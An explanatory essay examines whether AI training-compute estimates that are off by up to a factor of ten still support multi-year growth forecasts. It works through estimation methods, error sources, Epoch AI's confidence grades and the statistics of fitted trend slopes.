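# Whether training compute estimates within a factor of ten are good enough for multi-year forecasts

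## Training compute and the claim that a factor of ten is close enough

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. During training, computers run the model over a large body of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, as they go. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis by OpenAI, counts about 5 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about a billion times as much.

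A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) compares the count to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. The four-part series also explains that "training compute" usually covers only the final training run. It excludes the other runs developers make to tune a model, which typically number in the dozens to hundreds.

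Researchers also differ on whether to count a combined multiplication and addition, which chips often perform as a single step, as one operation or two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts two. A reader who mixes the conventions will be off by a factor of two even if the estimates are otherwise exact.

### Why forecasters track compute

OpenAI named better algorithms, data, and training compute as three drivers of progress in AI. Algorithms and data are hard to measure, whereas compute is a single quantity, and more of it has tended to bring better performance. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats compute as a quantifiable proxy for progress in the field.

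Forecasters also use training compute more directly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted a model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Heim reduces the model to two quantities, the compute needed to train such a system and the compute someone could afford in a given year. The affordable amount is the product of how much compute a dollar buys, how many dollars a developer will spend, and how much more each operation achieves as algorithms improve. Past training runs help set the starting level and the rate of increase.

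Most publications do not report training compute, so the figures in the databases are mostly estimates by outsiders. This is why it matters how large an error is acceptable.

### Orders of magnitude, growth rates and doubling times

The 121 models that Sevilla and colleagues plotted run from about 10^4 FLOP in the 1950s to about 10^24 in 2022. On an ordinary chart all but the last few would lie flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies compute by ten. One such step is an order of magnitude, or OOM. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the points fall along a straight line:

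log10 C(t) = a + b × t

Here C(t) is training compute in year t, a is the height of the line at year zero and b is its slope in OOM a year. Fitting such a line to the logarithm of compute against release date is a log-linear fit. The slope, the yearly growth factor g and the doubling time are three statements of one fact:

b = log10 g

doubling time in months = 12 × log10 2 / b = 3.61 / b

For growth of 4.5x a year, b = log10 4.5 = 0.65 OOM a year, and the doubling time is 3.61 / 0.65, or about 5.5 months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a range of 4x to 5x a year, with 4.5x at its middle, both to summarize the recent trend and as a baseline for expected growth. (Frontier models are those among the largest by training compute at release.) Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* gives a slightly higher figure for frontier language models, 5x a year since 2020. The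 table compares these rates with some older ones.

| Trend | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1959 to 2012 | 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months | 6.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x | 0.37 | 9.9 months | 2.7 years |
| Worked example | 4.5x | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
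| OpenAI, from 2012 (later work disputes this rate) | 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months | 0.9 years |

The last column also shows how many years of growth a tenfold error represents. On the slow trend before 2012, an estimate that is ten times too high places a model six or seven years ahead of its actual position. At 4.5x a year, the same error places it about eighteen months ahead.

### The claim and its sources

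The plainest statement of the claim is in a footnote to the second part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, where Heim concedes that existing estimates "might be good enough for trends over multiple years", assuming they are off by no more than a factor of ten. He still asks AI researchers to publish how much compute they use, because exact numbers would make data collection faster. He adds that current estimates use different methods, depending on what each paper discloses. Figures for the final training run also leave out the compute used for tuning and searching for designs, and they do not separate growth in spending from improvement in hardware.

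Heim offers no derivation, and both the "might" and the assumption are important qualifications. The tolerable error also depends on the use. In his appendix, Heim lists the defects of common compute metrics and writes that he does not think they matter for a trend that doubles every six months. They did matter in his earlier work on fitting AI systems to small devices, where error bars had to be narrower than a factor of ten.

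Three years earlier, OpenAI had set a stricter standard for its own estimates in *AI and Compute*, aiming to be "correct within a factor 2-3". For a minority of systems, the papers gave too little detail to count operations, so OpenAI estimated compute from the number of chips and the days of training. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude in those cases, though it expected typical errors of about a factor of two. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959, again aiming only for the right order of magnitude for systems before 2012.

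These tolerances look reasonable beside the growth that the charts covered. The main chart, from AlexNet to the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, spanned a 300,000-fold rise, or 5.5 OOM. A factor of three is 0.48 OOM, about an eleventh of that. The older data, at one doubling every two years for 53 years, cover roughly 8 OOM, so a tenfold error is about an eighth of the total. OpenAI accepted a larger error for the early systems, but it was not much larger relative to the total growth.

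AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, quotes OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip progress, under which compute would have doubled every 18 months and grown only 12-fold over the same period. In the worst case for this comparison, with tenfold errors, the AlexNet figure would be ten times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure ten times too high. The true rise would then be 3,000-fold, still 250 times what Moore's law would have given. The conclusion that AI training outpaced Moore's law would still hold, but the doubling time would go from 3.4 months to about 5.4, which cuts the yearly growth factor from more than 11 to less than 5.

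Estimates within a factor of ten are far too imprecise to measure growth over a single year. Suppose two frontier models are released a year apart, and the later one is trained on 4.5 times as much compute. If the estimate for the earlier model is ten times too high, compute will appear to have fallen by more than half.

The most explicit argument for trusting trends more than individual estimates comes from a study of dollar costs rather than compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of the final training runs of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, and found that it grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 0.56. The paper describes the growth rates as "more robust than any individual cost estimate", but adds that they also call for caution, especially in extrapolation.

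The reason is visible in the cost formula:

cost = C / (p × u × T)

The study's cost estimates follow log cost = log C − log p − log u − log T, where C is training compute, p is the chips' peak speed per dollar of purchase price, u is the share of that peak speed that training achieves, and T is how long the owner runs the chips before replacing them. The study assumed u = 35% and T = two years for every system. Both values could be wrong, but an error by the same factor for every system would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. For example, if the chips last four years, every cost halves and the line drops by 0.3 OOM. An error that changed between 2009 and 2022 could change the slope.

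The study contains some evidence that this happens in practice. For 48 systems, its author knew which chips the developers had used and could use the prices of those chips instead of estimating them from the general price trend for graphics processors. The resulting cost estimates were about twice as high on average, but the growth rate for those 48 systems was 0.44 OOM a year with either method.

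The forecasts for 2030 differ in precision for the same reason. From the fit to all 124 systems, Epoch AI predicted that the cost of an average notable system would rise by 3.6 OOM between the end of 2022 and the start of 2030, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 4.0. The top of that interval is about six times the bottom. The predicted cost in dollars was $500 million, with an interval from $90 million to $3 billion, so the top is more than thirty times the bottom. For any one system, the author judged overall that the true cost was between 0.4 and 10 times the better of the two estimates.

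The study also tested random errors. In each of 1,000 resamplings of the data, the author multiplied every compute figure by its own random factor between one half and two, then refitted the line. The bounds of the interval for the growth rate moved by at most 0.01. This is reassuring about independent errors of up to a factor of two, but the author did not test tenfold errors or errors shared by several models.

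### Four things that can be within a factor of ten

"Within a factor of ten" can describe four different quantities, and an error that size is harmless for some of them but far too large for another. Suppose the largest training run today takes 10^26 FLOP and compute grows 4.5x a year. In five years, the largest run would take about 1,800 times as much compute (4.5^5), or 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

- One model's estimate. The true figure for a particular model may be 10^25 or 10^27 instead of 10^26. Epoch AI labels its entries by 90% intervals of this kind: "Confident" means within about 3x, "Likely" within 10x and "Speculative" within 31x. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, is its example of a speculative entry. A forecaster who fits a line through dozens of models loses little from one such mistake.

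- The height of the whole trend. Every estimate may be too low by the same factor of ten. The five-year forecast should then be 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, but compute still multiplies by 1,800 on the way there. Anyone who wants to know how much larger future runs will be than present ones has lost nothing. Someone waiting for compute to pass a fixed level should expect it about a year and a half sooner.

- The projected end point. The forecast for year five may be right to within a factor of ten, so that the true value lies between 1.8 × 10^28 and 1.8 × 10^30. This is a standard for the finished forecast, and every earlier error counts against it, along with any change in the trend itself.

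- The yearly growth rate. The true growth factor may be ten times higher or lower than 4.5x. Compute would then either shrink to 0.45 of its level each year or multiply by 45.

A tenfold error in the growth rate makes a five-year forecast useless. After five years at 0.45x a year, the largest run would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of today's. At 45x a year, it would take 1.8 × 10^34. These results are ten orders of magnitude apart, and the forecaster could not say whether compute will rise or fall. Applying the factor of ten to the doubling time instead does not help. A doubling time of 55 months would leave compute about twice as high after five years, and one of half a month would multiply it by more than 10^32.

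Forecasting training compute to within a factor of ten requires a much more precise growth rate than that tolerance suggests, because errors in the yearly growth factor compound. Even if the starting level is exact, a forecast n years out lands within a factor of ten only if the yearly factor is right to within the nth root of ten. For five years that root is 1.58, so with a central estimate of 4.5x a year, true growth could be anywhere between 2.8x and 7.1x. For ten years it is 1.26, and the range narrows to 3.6x to 5.7x. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which is about the precision a ten-year forecast needs. Individual compute estimates with tenfold errors can still yield a growth rate that precise, provided very little of the error affects the slope.

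## How training compute is estimated and how large the errors are

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Otherwise, outsiders have to estimate it from the size of the model and its data, from the chips and the length of the training run, or from the finished model's test scores. The size of the error depends on which of these facts the developer disclosed and which the estimator had to guess.

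### Counting operations

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In a dense transformer, every token passes through every weight, or parameter. Each parameter multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, so a forward pass through the network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the weights. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass involves two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is therefore three times the forward pass:

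training compute ≈ 3 × 2 × N × D = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats if the developer trains on the data more than once.

Epoch AI works through the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. The developers trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens in all:

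3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP

The model has 213 million parameters, and the shortcut, 6 × N × D, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1.4 times the previous estimate. The gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The computer looks these values up instead of multiplying by them, so they require almost no computation. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

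A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks, called experts, so N should include only the parameters active for a given token.

### Multiplying chips by time

If the developer describes the hardware but not the model, the estimate comes from a different product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization, the share of peak speed that training achieves, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips.

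OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT image generator, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the chip-days figure comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model in 2020. It would normally have assumed 30% to 40% utilization, and chose the lower end because few networks meet all the conditions for the V100's top speed. At 40% utilization, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

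### Where both methods apply

OpenAI calculated both figures for several systems. The values below are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| System | Counting operations | Hardware time | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
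| VGG (image recognition) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

For AlexNet, the operation count is the product of 1.2 million images, 90 passes over the data and the number of operations needed to process one image. The hardware estimate is based on two graphics chips running for five and a half days at an assumed utilization of 33%. Epoch AI compared the two methods for a few models and found that the estimates differed by no more than 1.7x.

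This agreement is good evidence about utilization. The operation count does not depend on utilization, so dividing it by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives the utilization the developers achieved. This was about 31% for AlexNet and 24% for Neural Architecture Search, both fairly close to OpenAI's usual assumption of 33%. The match for DeepSpeech2 is less convincing because OpenAI assumed 50% for that model. At 33%, the hardware figure would have been about 0.17, leaving a gap of 1.8x between the two estimates.

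The two estimates can agree and still both be wrong, because both rely on the developer's own description. If a paper leaves out a stage of training, both estimates will omit it. The comparison is also possible only for models whose developers disclosed enough for two separate calculations. A gap of 1.7x among those models is weak evidence of the likely error for a model whose size, data and hardware are all secret.

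### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For secret models, Epoch AI often works backwards from performance. It collects benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests, for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute, then reads off the compute that would give the secret model's score. The estimate is the median over all available benchmarks. In its simplest form, with scores s between 0 and 1, the curve and its inverse are:

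s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log10 C − m)))

log10 C = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here m is the point on the compute scale where the score reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the score rises. If k = 2, for example, a rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 OOM to the compute estimate, a factor of 1.3, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.37 OOM, a factor of 2.4. A few points of noise near the top of a benchmark can therefore more than double the compute estimate.

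Models with better algorithms get higher scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates the compute of any model that is more efficient than the reference group. Epoch AI therefore restricted the reference group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because algorithmic progress would have made its compute look too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering. These estimates cannot serve as evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores, so Epoch marks them to let researchers filter them out.

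### Sources of error and their size

The table lists the main sources of error and a representative size for each. The factors for cluster size and duration come from the ranges Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Source of error | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 40% assumed, 30% to 50% possible | up to 1.3x |
| Number format | V100 with or without its fast 16-bit circuits | 4x |
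| Format, when the chip is also unknown | Yearly average speeds, 16-bit against 32-bit | 3x to 12x |
| Mixture of experts | All eight experts counted when each token uses two | up to 4x, always too high |
| Number of chips | 40,000 to 100,000 | 1.6x either way |
| Length of the run | 90 to 165 days | 1.4x either way |
| Amount of data | "Trillions" of tokens, read as 2 to 20 trillion | 3x either way |

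Utilization varies more than the usual range of 30% to 50% suggests. Epoch AI lists reported values of 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 30% for both would overestimate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 1.2 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.9. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a forum summary of the same guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but say they are uncertain which rate is best.

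The number format can matter more than utilization, especially for older models. Chips process 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, and many papers do not state which was used. If the chip is also unknown, Epoch AI suggests using an average peak speed for the year of publication. In those averages, the 16-bit speed is about 3 times the 32-bit speed for 2017 and about 12 times for 2018. Assuming the wrong format for a 2018 model would therefore put the estimate off by more than a factor of ten, even with no other errors. The averages are based on only 35 publications, so these ratios are uncertain.

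When several inputs are uncertain, their errors multiply, but they are unlikely all to be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent, the combined error in OOM is roughly the square root of the sum of squares:

combined error = √(e1² + e2² + e3²)

For GPT-4.5, the uncertainty is 0.20 orders of magnitude (OOM) in the number of chips, 0.13 in the length of the run and about 0.11 in utilization. Together they come to 0.26 OOM, or 1.8x in either direction. If all three inputs were at the same end of their ranges, the error would be 2.8x. So an estimate can have several moderately uncertain inputs and still be well within a factor of ten, as long as no single input is badly wrong.

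Estimates also depend on what counts as training compute, and this source of uncertainty has grown. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the initial pass over a large body of text, as for the post-training that refines the result. Leaving out post-training therefore changed the total by only about 1%. Since late 2024, developers have expanded post-training quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Two tenfold increases would raise it from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount, and an estimate that counted only pre-training would then be half the true total. Because the omitted share would be growing, such estimates would also understate how fast training compute is increasing. Epoch AI adds that when a large model writes training data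 for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI summarizes these uncertainties with three confidence grades. Its database page describes "Confident" records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", but the grades are 90% intervals, so about one estimate in ten should fall outside its range. The last two columns below assume that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

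| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Chance of being within 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 0.29 OOM | over 99% |
| Likely | 10x either way | 0.61 OOM | 90% |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 0.91 OOM | about 73% |

Epoch AI grades a compute estimate as Confident if the developer reports the figures directly, or if the estimate needs no assumptions beyond a guess at hardware utilization, which usually falls within a narrow range. Further ambiguity can lower the grade to Likely. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a model for medical data that its developers trained for a week on one V100 GPU. They did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

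Speculative records rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts that the developer has not published. GPT-4 has this grade because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or data in its technical report. Epoch AI based its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on secondhand reports that gave only a rough idea of the chips and the length of the run. The estimate therefore does not meet the condition of being within a factor of ten at 90% confidence, although GPT-4 is one of the most important points on any chart of recent AI progress.

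Taken literally, the grade gives GPT-4 an interval from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom is less than twice the 3.6 × 10^23 that *Transformative AI and Compute* quotes for GPT-3, and the top is above Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The interval is probably too wide, because the grades have only three steps and each record gets a single grade, set by the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of OpenAI's later GPT-4o separately, its 10th and 90th percentiles were 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, only 2.2x either way. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 is "Low-precision" and several other models are "Speculative".

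### Checks against known figures

The most systematic test is of compute estimates based on benchmarks. Epoch AI took models whose training compute it knew, left out one or several at a time, and estimated their compute from the remaining models.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
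| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |

The average error over all the tests was 2.2x, with a 90% interval from 1.1x to 5.0x. These errors are all within a factor of ten, but the tests used models whose developers had published the necessary details. The method is meant for closed models, which may differ from the reference group in ways outsiders can't check.

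The estimates for GPT-4.5 suggest that the error can be larger there. Its benchmark scores give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the middle of the hardware ranges above gives 2.7 × 10^26, four times as much. The second figure assumes about 63,000 Nvidia H100s running for 122 days at 40% utilization, with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers. Even 40,000 chips for 90 days would give 1.2 × 10^26 at the same utilization. The higher estimate is more plausible because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP count, but that estimate has not been checked against a number from OpenAI.

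Developers' statements provide partial checks on a few estimates. Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which developed the model, has said that it cost "a few $10M's to train". If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization, one dollar buys about 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The benchmark estimate is at the top of that range and could be up to 2.5 times too high.

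Statements by the startup Inflection provide an indirect check on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. But it had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. If the newer model used at least that much, GPT-4 must have used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure. This supports the estimate only if Inflection knew GPT-4's true compute, and it may have relied on the same rumours as everyone else.

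Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a 10^26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Willison (2025), a software developer. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with that statement, but the match does not test the estimate, because Epoch AI derived it from Anthropic's comments about the cost.

None of these cases compares an outsider's estimate for a closed frontier model with an exact figure that its developer later released. Testing the methods on open models is also difficult. When a reader suggested measuring the exact compute of a model with public code, such as GPT-J, Sevilla and colleagues replied that they had tried and found the measuring software "surprisingly buggy".

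### What developers disclose now

Disclosure was already incomplete in 2023, when training compute was known for 44 of the 70 notable base models, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It took the figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2, and gave no number for eight of the others. It thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out.

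For closed models released in 2025, the published figures are very uneven:

| Model | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Public statements by xAI |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guess from earlier Claude models; probable range 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
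| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Guess from earlier Claude models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| GPT-5 | No figure; "very likely" below GPT-4.5 | Reasoning about OpenAI's priorities and limits |
| o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure; probably above 10^25 | Capabilities and the developers' resources |

Even the compute estimate for Grok 4 is imprecise, because xAI's statements are "often vague", according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, more than a year after the model's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, though someone may have trained a larger model since then without making it public.

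Few training compute estimates exist for the newest closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by capability, but its entries from mid-September to mid-November 2026 give no training compute for either. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use in total. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), these estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models).

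A developer's total compute sets an upper limit on its largest training run, but that limit can be more than ten times too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 implies that the final run cost about $370 million, or 7% of that total. An outsider who knew only the total would have to guess the share. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos, one of its 2026 models, with around 10^27 FLOP. His figure depends on a similar guess because he based it on the company's overall compute supply.

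## Why independent errors largely cancel in a long trend

Errors in individual compute estimates change the slope of a trend line only if the early estimates are off by a different factor, on average, than the late ones. When errors are independent, that difference is rarely large. In a long record with many models, every stretch of years contains both overestimates and underestimates, so most of their effect on the slope cancels. The remaining error depends on the size of the individual errors, the number of models and the number of years they cover.

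### The error in a fitted slope

Take n models with release dates spread evenly over T years, and suppose each compute estimate has its own random error with a standard deviation of σ, in OOM. A rough way to measure growth is to average the logarithm of compute in each half of the record, then divide the difference by T/2, the number of years between the midpoints of the halves. Each average covers n/2 models, so its error is σ/√(n/2). The difference between the two averages has an error √2 times as large, or 2σ/√n, and dividing by T/2 gives the error in the growth rate:

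error in growth rate ≈ 4σ / (T√n)

A log-linear fit does slightly better because it gives more weight to models near the ends of the record. The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

b = Σ (t_i − t̄) × y_i / Σ (t_i − t̄)²

where t_i is a model's release date, y_i is the logarithm of its compute and t̄ is the average date. An error e_i in one estimate therefore moves the slope by (t_i − t̄) × e_i / Σ (t_i − t̄)². The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard error of the slope is σ / √Σ (t_i − t̄)². Dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12, which makes the sum about nT²/12:

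standard error of the slope = σ√12 / (T√n)

Since √12 is 3.46, the fit is a little more precise than the comparison of halves, which has a 4 in the same place.

The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to the length of the record, but only with the square root of the number of models. Doubling the number of years therefore halves the error, while doubling the number of models cuts it by a factor of 1.4. More models help by averaging out errors, and more years spread the remaining error over a longer period. If a line is drawn between two estimates and one is ten times too high, the slope is off by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year when the estimates are two years apart, but only by 0.1 when they are ten years apart.

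A longer record usually contains more models. If developers release ten notable models a year, going from two years of data to ten multiplies both T and n by five, and the error shrinks by a factor of 5 × √5, or about 11.

### Worked cases with tenfold errors

Suppose that 90% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, as in Epoch AI's "Likely" grade. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so σ = 1/1.645 = 0.61 OOM. The 90% interval for the slope also extends 1.645 standard errors either way, and the two factors cancel:

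90% margin for the slope = √12 / (T√n) OOM a year

For a line through only two models, the slope is the difference between their log compute estimates divided by T, and its margin of error is √2/T. The table applies these margins to a true growth rate of 4.5x a year.

| Record | 90% margin (OOM a year) | Error in the yearly factor | Range of fitted growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 models over ten years | 0.035 | 1.08x | 4.2x to 4.9x |
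| 20 models over two years | 0.39 | 2.4x | 1.8x to 11x |
| 2 models, ten years apart | 0.14 | 1.4x | 3.2x to 6.2x |
| 2 models, two years apart | 0.71 | 5x | 0.9x to 23x |

With 100 models over ten years, tenfold errors in the compute estimates produce an error of only about 8% in the yearly growth factor. A ten-year forecast will be correct to within a factor of ten if the growth factor is correct to within a factor of 1.26, and an 8% error is well within that limit. With 20 models over two years, the error is too large even for a five-year forecast, which requires the growth factor to be correct to within a factor of 1.58.

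Two models ten years apart give a more precise estimate of the growth rate than 20 models spread over two years. About 150 models would have to appear within two years to match that pair, and about 2,500 to match 100 models spread over ten years. Epoch AI's whole database, which goes back to 1950, has over 3,700 models.

A single bad estimate barely changes the growth rate fitted to the long record. If the figure for the last of the 100 models is ten times too high, the fitted rate rises from 4.5x to 4.56x. The same mistake at the end of the two-year record raises the rate to about 6x. In the middle of either record, it shifts the whole line up slightly without changing the slope.

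The 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues shows the effect of a trend's length in real data. They fitted lines to several periods and gave a 95% interval for each doubling time. The last column below converts those intervals to OOM a year.

| Period | Models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Margin (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 0.05 |
| 2010 to 2016 | 20 | 5.3 (3.9 to 8.5) | 0.25 |
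| 2016 to 2022 | 79 | 6.7 (4.9 to 10.0) | 0.19 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 0.07 |

The 19 oldest models have the narrowest margin because they cover almost six decades. Joining the two shorter periods after 2010 cuts the margin to less than half of what either gives alone, even though the later period already had 79 models. The comparison across eras is approximate because models may have clustered more tightly around the line in some periods than in others.

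### Epoch AI's growth rates by period

Epoch AI's growth rates show the same contrast between long and short records. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted lines to 333 notable models released since 2010 and to several subsets of them. A model counted as notable if it was highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, had historical importance or was widely used. To get an interval for each slope, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the list of models, allowing repeats, and fits a line to it. The middle 90% of the slopes from 1,000 repetitions form the interval.

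| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Frontier language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
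| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Five flagship GPT models | Not stated | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |

(For frontier language models, the article calls the interval 90% in one place and 80% in another.)

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate for notable models since February 2022 to check whether the trend had continued after its previous analysis. The central estimate of 4.4x agrees with the long-run rate, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is also consistent with a sharp slowdown or a large acceleration.

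The five GPT models, probably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, give an even wider interval. A later list from Epoch AI puts GPT-3.5 at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2022 and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023. This eightfold rise in under four months is equivalent to more than 1,000x a year, so any bootstrap sample that relies mainly on this pair produces an implausibly steep slope. Epoch AI called the trend "incredibly noisy" and preferred its figure of 5.3x for all of OpenAI's top models.

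Epoch AI has since updated some of these rates. Its November 2026 dashboard lists growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, narrower than the 2024 interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch also reports that compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. Few estimates exist for the newest closed models, so the 5x rate probably describes 2020 to 2025 better than 2026.

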